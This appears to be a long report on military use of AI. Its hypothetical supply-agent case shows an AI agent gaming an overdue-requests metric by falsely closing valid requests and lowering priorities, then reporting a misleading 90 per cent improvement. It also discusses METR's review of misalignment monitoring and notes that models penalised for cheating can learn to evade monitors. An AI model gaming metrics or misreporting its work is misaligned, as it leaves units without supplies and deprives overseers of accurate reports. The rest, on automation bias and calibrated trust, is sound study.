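People can also raise a number without improving the outcome. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a London defence research institute, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". A staff under that pressure could list six buildings in one compound as six targets. Staffs also usually strike the most important targets first, so later strikes tend to achieve less while adding just as much to the count.

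Feldstein's criticism has limits, because a strike count is a good measure of whether planners, aircraft and munitions can keep up a given pace. Wars also go badly for many reasons, including unclear aims and failed diplomacy, so the outcome in Iran doesn't show how much harm came from relying on the count. But it shows that a force can strike thousands of targets without getting the result it wants. A commander could compare the count with figures closer to the campaign's purpose, such as the number of enemy missile launches or ships passing through the strait each week. These can mislead too, since launches also fall when an enemy is saving missiles for later. But they depend partly on what the enemy does, so a staff can't improve them just by redefining a target. Reviewing a strike afterward can add evidence of what it achieved.

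### A supply agent and its overdue requests

Reward hacking would probably look much duller in an ordinary headquarters. In a hypothetical case, a brigade with 120 overdue supply requests tells an agent to minimise the number overdue. The agent can order transport, edit requests and close them. Two weeks later, the dashboard shows 12 overdue. The table shows what happened to the original 120 requests, using invented numbers.

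| What the agent did | Requests | Overdue on the dashboard? | Does the unit have the item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the item delivered | 30 | No | Yes |
| Closed a real duplicate | 8 | No | Not needed |
| Closed a valid request as "duplicate" or "no reply" | 40 | No | No |
| Lowered the priority, which moved the due date | 30 | No | No |
| Left it as it was | 12 | Yes | No |

The agent can accurately report that the number of overdue items has fallen by 90 per cent, but units are still waiting for 82 items. If clerks used to get 45 items delivered from a similar backlog in two weeks, the brigade is worse off than before.

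Some other obvious measures would also hide the problem. Average delivery time covers only items that arrived, so it improves when the agent drops the slow ones. The number of requests closed rises with every false closure.

The brigade can expose the problem by saving a copy of the request list on the first day and counting how many of those requests later have a receipt signed by the unit that asked for the item. After the eight duplicates are removed, 30 of the remaining 112 requests have one, or 27 per cent. The clerks' 45 would have been 40 per cent. The check works because closing a request doesn't remove it from the saved list, and the receipts come from people who know whether the item arrived. It also depends on the agent being unable to edit either record.

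An agent could still raise the number of receipts by delivering printer paper first and leaving the engines until last. A commander who cares about keeping vehicles running should therefore also have the maintenance unit count the vehicles that are off the road for lack of a part.

The brigade can also phone some of the units to ask about ten closures picked at random. Even if only 10 of the 48 closures were wrong, it would have a more than 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

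Whether this is reward hacking depends partly on the brigade's own rules. If staff are supposed to close any request whose sender hasn't replied within five days, some of the closures were correct under a bad rule. METR found the boundary between reward hacking and legitimate behaviour "surprisingly ambiguous" even in programming tasks. The remedy is much the same either way. The agent can suggest closing a request or changing its priority, but the unit that made the request has to confirm the change. METR prefers fixing the loophole to penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating, because the model can learn from such penalties to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Adding "do not close valid requests" to the instructions is worth doing, but METR's experiment with o3 suggests that staff shouldn't rely on it.

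### What a developer's assurance covers

Few units can test a model thoroughly, so officers will often rely on the developer's statement that it is safe. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, concluded that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting against what its developers or users intend.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher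 risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An assurance that a model is safe because its abilities are limited becomes weaker as models become more capable, so an officer needs to know which version it covers and when it was made. It also doesn't cover the brigade's problem, because a model that poses little risk of catastrophe can still wrongly close 40 valid supply requests, which takes no unusual ability.

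Officers should also ask how much an outside reviewer saw. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. METR had much more access for two assessments published in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see the main conclusions but can't check much of the evidence behind them.

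The Pentagon has replaced Claude, so American officers need to ask OpenAI, Google and xAI the same questions. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish a summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. A supplier's assurance, especially one that outsiders have reviewed, is a reason to try a model, but before a unit lets an agent close requests, it also needs results from its own tasks, checked against records the agent can't change.

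## Over-trust and under-trust in automated advice

Even with test results from its own tasks, a unit has to decide whether to follow each recommendation the system makes. Officers can accept bad advice or reject good advice, and warning them against one mistake can lead them to make more of the other.

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission when he acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a fuel truck that the software labelled a launcher. He makes an error of omission when the software raises no alert and he therefore misses a launcher visible in the video. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributes both errors to people using automated cues instead of searching and thinking for themselves.

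Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct automated advice when the evidence gives reason to accept it. An officer who ignores a detector with a poor record isn't showing algorithm aversion, even if the detector turns out to be right that time, because the choice was sensible. Following one wrong recommendation doesn't prove over-trust either, because someone who sensibly follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will still be wrong five times.

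Researchers knew about both problems long before current AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-use "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, noted that operators often make both mistakes.

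Lee and See argue that trust guides how much people rely on a system that is too complex for them to understand fully, as AI is for nearly every officer. The aim is calibrated trust, in which a person's reliance matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. Model calibration, by contrast, concerns the machine's stated confidence.

Official guidance gives more attention to over-trust than to under-trust. A declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training to reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. They argue that under-trust can do just as much damage as over-trust. Their example is the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected correct information from its combat system before shooting down an Iranian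 airliner in 1988.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose a system identifies vehicles for an officer. In clear conditions, which make up 80 per cent of cases, it is right 95 per cent of the time. In dust or fog, it is right only 40 per cent of the time. The officer working alone is right 75 per cent of the time in either condition. His accuracy depends on when he follows the system:

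always following = 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

never following = 75%

following only in clear conditions = 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91%

The table shows the mistakes he would make over 1,000 vehicles.

| When he follows the system | Mistakes in 800 clear cases | Mistakes in 200 degraded cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40 | 120 | 84% |
| Never | 200 | 50 | 75% |
| Only in clear conditions | 40 | 50 | 91% |
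| Only in degraded conditions | 200 | 120 | 68% |

An officer who knows only that the system is right 84 per cent of the time and he is right 75 per cent of the time would always follow it. Over 1,000 cases he would make 160 mistakes, most of them in the fifth of cases where he was the better judge. He would make only 90 if he relied on his own judgement in those cases and followed the system in the rest.

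Using the software only when the picture is poor, as in the last row, is worse here than ignoring it altogether. The habit is tempting because an officer who can see a vehicle clearly may feel no need for help.

The system's average accuracy also changes with the weather. If dust degrades half the cases in a season, accuracy falls to 67.5 per cent, which is lower than the officer's, even though the software hasn't changed.

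Real officers also do worse in fog. If the officer in this example is right 80 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 55 per cent in fog, he still averages 75 per cent, but following the system only in clear conditions now gives 87 per cent accuracy instead of 91. If his accuracy in fog is below the system's 40 per cent, he should follow the system there too. He therefore needs to know the system's success rate and his own in each condition, but his unit may never have measured his.

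The officer also has to recognise which condition he is in. If he notices only half of the degraded cases, his accuracy is 87.5 per cent. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer who treats every recommendation as 84 per cent reliable is correct on average, but his trust has no resolution.

### What people did in simulated cockpits

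Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias with NASA support. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press.

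The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the right choice was clear whenever the aid conflicted with them. The averages below are calculated from the scores in Skitka's report.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
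| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall because it was right on 88 of the 100 events. But students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They scored almost exactly the same as the aid. If they had handled the 12 events it got wrong as well as the students without it did, they would have scored about 95.

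These students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, so an officer who says he distrusts a system may still not be checking it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

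They might have looked at the gauges and believed the aid anyway, or they might not have looked. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that the errors in the simulator came mainly from not looking. However, these students had no other work to do, and they had exact reliability figures that few real screens display.

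Expertise gives limited protection against automation bias. Mosier and Skitka's team also tested pilots in airline-style "glass cockpits", which use electronic displays, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. In a further experiment, students made as many errors in two-person crews as they did alone. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in experts as well as novices, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not overcome it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Competing tasks are a particular concern in a headquarters, where the person confirming detections may also be answering messages and briefing a superior.

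### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, people had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomized whether the advice was right.

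Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, officers given a short introduction to AI could rely on it more than officers given none.

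The evidence for this curve is weakest at the top of the scale, where it falls. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The highest background score was 0.86 out of 1, where the published formula gives about a 19 per cent chance of changing an answer. The formula gives 16 per cent only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. So the best-informed people in the sample may have behaved much like the least informed.

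Half of the advice was right, so people who changed their answers were not necessarily over-trusting it; some were using good advice to correct a mistake. A better sign of calibrated trust is whether people can tell good advice from bad, and knowledge did seem to help with this. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

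People also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and parts of the aircraft were hidden. Changing more often is reasonable if the adviser has a clearer view than they do. If poor visibility affects both equally, changing more often is the habit that scored 68 per cent in the table.

### What US officers say they trust

Most officers know more about weapons than the public does, and they are responsible for the results of using them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment that Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies at random to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended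 on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. *Trust but Verify*, his article for the Modern War Institute, describes varying nine attributes of AI-enhanced weapons, including how forces used them, for what outcomes and with what oversight.

The blog Higher Education Whisperer (2024) summarises a finding that US military personnel were most comfortable with non-lethal AI and would trust lethal AI more if it protected their own troops. Protecting troops is a good reason to accept a risk, but it has no bearing on how often a system is right. Officers who trust systems more for that reason may be less inclined to check the ones they most want to work.

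An officer may also authorise an AI system without trusting it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) calls this a serious problem. The students in Skitka's simulator similarly followed the aid even though they rated it as less reliable than it was. Surveys of attitudes therefore can't show what an officer will do when given a recommendation.

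### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their behaviour with that of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. The two groups had almost the same rate of what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the survey group.

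Taken at face value, these figures would mean that cadets resist bad advice well but also reject a lot of good advice. The finding about good advice depends on what the researchers counted.

Their article describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals appear to include trials in which the AI agreed. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The article reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the article reports 1,592. With two possible answers and advice that was right or wrong at random, the AI should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those trials.

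The study counts advice as followed only when a cadet changes his answer to match it, which inflates its figure for "algorithm aversion". If a cadet correctly calls an aircraft friendly, the AI agrees, and he keeps his answer, the study counts him as having rejected correct advice. A cadet who got every first answer right and never changed one would score about 50 per cent for aversion, and so would a cadet who ignored the AI completely.

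A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters, if we assume that half the advice was right and that cadets' first answers were as accurate as in their practice rounds (77 per cent).

| AI advice | Cadet's first answer | Trials (approximate) | Changed to match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 199 | Already matched |
| Right | Wrong | 59 | 29 |
| Wrong | Right | 199 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 59 | Already matched |

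Only the 59 trials in the second row gave cadets a chance to reject advice that would have corrected them. They rejected it in about half of those trials. The same method gives an estimate of about 80 per cent for the public, so the two groups may differ a good deal. But these estimates are sensitive to how often people's first answers were right. If cadets' first answers were right 85 per cent of the time in the easy rounds, their rejection rate would drop to about a quarter. The published totals are not enough to determine how common algorithm aversion was in either group.

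The finding on wrong advice is more reliable. In each of the 20 cadet cases and 143 public cases, a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The extra trials only make the rates look too low. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. The public got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer, and people who click carelessly will sometimes abandon a right answer by accident. The difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill and effort.

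Military training wasn't assigned at random, so the cadets and the public group differed in other ways too. The academy selects its cadets, 59 per cent of whom studied science or engineering subjects, compared with 36 per cent of the public group, and 72 per cent of whom were men, compared with 43 per cent. The public group came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference in results.

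General knowledge of AI seems a poor explanation for the difference between cadets and the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets are further along the Dunning-Kruger curve. But the cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, and reliance peaks at about 0.42 according to the formula in Horowitz and Kahn's study. This comparison is loose because the two studies weight the score differently. Within the West Point study, however, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for their group.

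The study's best sign of calibrated trust is that cadets took account of how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The public barely distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets were using the only evidence they had about the adviser's quality, but the descriptions were worthless in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were right half the time. A supplier's claim of extensive testing can mislead an officer in the same way.

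Advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time alone would have done best to ignore it whenever he could see the aircraft properly. The experiment therefore favoured cadets who distrusted the advice. It doesn't show whether cadets would make good use of a system that was right 95 per cent of the time, which is the harder part of calibrated trust. It also didn't test errors of omission, since no trial required a cadet to notice something that the system had failed to report.

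### Why a more accurate system can produce more automation bias

Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Part of the reason is that someone checking an accurate system seldom finds a mistake. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer who catches every mistake finds one every three hours and 20 minutes on average. At an error rate of one in 200, the interval rises to about 67 hours. A reviewer with other urgent work will be tempted to check less, and may be right to do so for minor decisions.

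Reviewers of a very accurate system also get less practice at recognising its mistakes. If six reviewers in a headquarters share 216 targets a day, and the system is wrong once in 200 times, it makes about one mistake a day. Each reviewer would see one about every six working days, among some 200 correct recommendations.

More automation bias doesn't always mean more mistakes in total. The number of wrong recommendations that take effect equals the number the system makes multiplied by the share of those that people follow. The invented figures below show how one can rise while the other falls over 1,000 recommendations.

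| System accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Share of these that people follow | Wrong recommendations that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 95% | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| 98% | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The second system makes half as many errors as the first, but more errors go uncaught because people check much less. The third system produces the strongest automation bias but the fewest mistakes. On these figures, a commander would choose the third, even though its reviewers catch only two of its 20 errors.

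That choice assumes the system stays as accurate as it was. Suppose the third system moves to a new theatre, where its accuracy falls to 80 per cent, and its reviewers keep following 90 per cent of its wrong recommendations out of habit. Of 200 wrong recommendations, 180 would take effect. If the first system's accuracy also fell to 80 per cent and its reviewers stayed as watchful as before, 60 would take effect.

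## What brings trust closer to reliability

Reviewers who keep following a system after its accuracy has dropped are relying on a record that no longer applies. Researchers have tried to remedy this by showing people the system's confidence or its reasons, making them decide before seeing its advice, letting them experience its failures, holding them accountable, and adding a second reader. Many of these remedies change how much people rely on a system, but calibrated trust requires people to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is harder to improve.

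### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, such as identifying a vehicle, it did 0.27 worse than the better of the two.

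Much depended on which partner was stronger. They discuss one experiment that used the same design, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't pick out the AI's mistakes, so he overrules some of its right answers. Across all the experiments, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

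Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis* and found the same pattern in newer research. They had AI agents find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the direction of these results is more certain than their size.

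### Confidence displays and explanations

A confidence display can show people which recommendations need a closer look only if the system's mistakes are concentrated among its low-confidence answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which this was true. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. In one task, workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was favourable. The AI got eight wrong, and seven of those were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

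Workers alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Someone who simply accepted the AI's 25 most confident answers and judged the other 25 with 82 per cent accuracy would do about as well, getting 44 or 45 of the 50 right. But every group that saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the confidence figure contributed. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, confidence displays made no significant difference.

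The researchers had also corrected the AI's confidence figures against known cases beforehand. Displaying uncorrected figures can do harm, as it would have with the Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition program. Somebody has to repeat the correction when conditions change.

Explanations are meant to let people see when the AI's reasoning has gone wrong. Some of Bansal's workers also saw highlighted phrases that had most influenced the AI's answer. They scored 88 per cent on the beer reviews, no better than workers without explanations. In that task and in another using law-school admission questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it either way. On the book reviews, however, an explanation helped people reject wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the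 AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of these studies, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. A box around one vehicle in a drone image could similarly lead an analyst to neglect the rest of the image.

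An explanation is more useful when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. Participants solved mazes, where tracing a proposed route is usually quicker than finding one. In a headquarters, staff can check a battalion's location more easily from a link to the one report that gives it than from a paragraph about why the location is plausible.

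Some of the evidence on explanations is encouraging. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, but their 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. Today's language models may give more useful explanations than older systems did. But the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and a larger average gain doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

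### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees the machine's answer first tends to start from it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think for themselves. Their 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. In one design, workers answered first and could then revise. In another they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The comparison group got the answer and an explanation at once. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

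| Condition | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forced reflection helped, but people still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Over all the questions it made almost no difference, with 57 per cent right against 56. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forced reflection, at roughly 67 per cent against 72. This small gap could be chance, or reflection may have led people to reject some good advice along with the bad. The method therefore makes most sense where acting on a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a strike.

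The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a short delay. Workers found the forced designs more complex, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

Later results are mixed. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to go along with wrong AI advice if they saw it before forming a view. Cabitza and colleagues found that radiologists and cardiologists made better diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's answer first, although wrong advice then did more damage. Doctors who decided first sometimes kept their own view when they should have reconsidered it after the AI disagreed, and later relied too much on the AI when it agreed. Selten and colleagues found that 124 police officers mainly followed recommendations that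 matched their own judgement. An analyst who has already written "launcher" may likewise treat a mistaken "launcher" from the software as confirmation. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which none of three forcing methods reduced bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Committing first also takes as long as doing the job without the software, so a headquarters that needs 20 minutes to review a target properly would still need 20 minutes. It could reserve the method for decisions it can't reverse and for a random sample of the rest. Cutting the review time is risky. Cao and colleagues, whose study is also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people with less time for the final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion.

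Staff can't write an entire plan before looking at the AI's draft, but they can answer questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed did less, though participants thought them more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been worse than asking one. For a river crossing, the better question would be "What does this plan take for granted about the bridge?"

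### Failures in training, and why vigilance fades

Warning people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other half. The first time it missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail in training.

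The groups were tiny, but the gap between them was unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared at the second missed fault, which 22 per cent of one group and 18 per cent of the other overlooked. The warned students had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, but in a military operation that first failure might kill someone.

The lesson also didn't carry over to other kinds of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Trainees therefore need to experience each kind of failure they may face. With a detector, that means missed launchers as well as false alarms, and with a language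 model, omitted facts as well as invented ones.

A larger experiment supports the method. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave 88 students a similar aid, which made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail followed that diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review from the same year, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the experimental evidence suggests that exposure to failures can make it less common. Both experiments tested people on the day of the training or the first failure, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

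Seeing a system fail early can make people distrust it too much. In the longer sessions, students who saw an early failure never regained as much trust as the others had, even after a long run of correct diagnoses. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Instructors can guard against this by also including cases in which the system was right and the trainee was wrong.

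Vigilance fades because checking an accurate system takes effort every time but seldom finds a mistake. Someone who skips a check almost never suffers for it, which strengthens the habit of skipping. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. Their data don't confirm it, since students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to follow a wrong one than students who had seen five. But a two-hour session may be too short to show a habit that forms over months of duty.

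People can also look at information without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem to have looked at the readings without absorbing them. A log showing that an officer opened every image is therefore weak evidence that he examined them.

One possible remedy is to plant known errors among the real work. In the headquarters described earlier, each of the six reviewers meets a real error only about once every six working days. Planting six errors among the 216 daily targets would give each reviewer one a day and take up less than 3 per cent of the reviews. Commanders would also learn what share of errors their reviewers catch. Someone would have to ensure that no planted target could reach a pilot. The student experiments make the idea plausible but did not test it.

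### Accountability and a second reader

There is only weak evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to justify how they reached a decision, although that expectation gives them a reason to check the advice they used. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling them about possible errors made them check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy and that making checking easier would help more.

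Requiring a reviewer to record which evidence he examined and why it persuaded him is a stronger form of accountability than reminding him that he is responsible, and it might work better. But the record takes time to write, and an officer who fears blame may find it easier to defend a decision that agrees with the software. Accountability also doesn't give a reviewer more time when he has three minutes for a review that needs 20.

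A second reader can catch mistakes the first misses. If each catches 60 per cent of errors independently, only 16 per cent get past both. But readers who see the same recommendation may make the same mistake, or each may assume the other has checked. Working in pairs did not help Skitka's students, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also found that automation bias affects teams.

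The experiments on the order of advice suggest that a second reader should see neither the software's answer nor the first reader's, though this evidence is indirect. Double review would also halve the number of targets the six reviewers can check in a day. A headquarters could save time by calling a second reader only when the first disagrees with the software, but it would then miss every case in which both make the same mistake. It could instead assign a second reader to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as all targets near civilians, even when the first reader agrees with the software.

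### When the model changes

Experienced users learn where a system goes wrong as well as how often, and an update can make that knowledge useless. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people and an AI sorted objects into defective and sound ones. Players could raise their scores only by learning when to trust the AI, which might, for example, fail on blue squares. Teams did better after an update that left it failing only on small blue squares. When an update made the AI more accurate overall but moved its mistakes to different objects, teams did worse than those with no update, because people had to relearn the pattern.

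In a hypothetical example, a detector makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 vehicles, all on vehicles under trees. Its users have learned to inspect those vehicles and correct 80 of the mistakes, so 20 get through. An update cuts the total to 60 mistakes, but all 60 involve vehicles at dusk. Users keep inspecting vehicles under trees and correct none of the new mistakes, so three times as many get through as before, even though the detector makes fewer mistakes.

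Developers retrained some of Maven's detection algorithms overnight, so a change of this kind could arrive between two shifts. A higher accuracy figure from the supplier would not reveal it. The unit needs a list of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which it can make by running both on the same few hundred known images. Large language models rarely fail in patterns as neat as blue squares, so their users may have less precise knowledge of failures for an update to invalidate. Testing an update before adopting it also keeps the old detector in use for longer, which is a particular problem if that detector is failing in snow.

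### Students, online workers and doctors

Almost all of this evidence comes from civilians. The online workers who judged reviews and meals faced no enemy and no pressing deadline. The engineering students had other tasks to attend to, so their experiments were somewhat closer to work in a headquarters. Doctors may be the best stand-in for officers, because they are trained professionals who answer for their decisions. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti also review, gave 27 radiologists wrong AI scores for some mammograms. When the score was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

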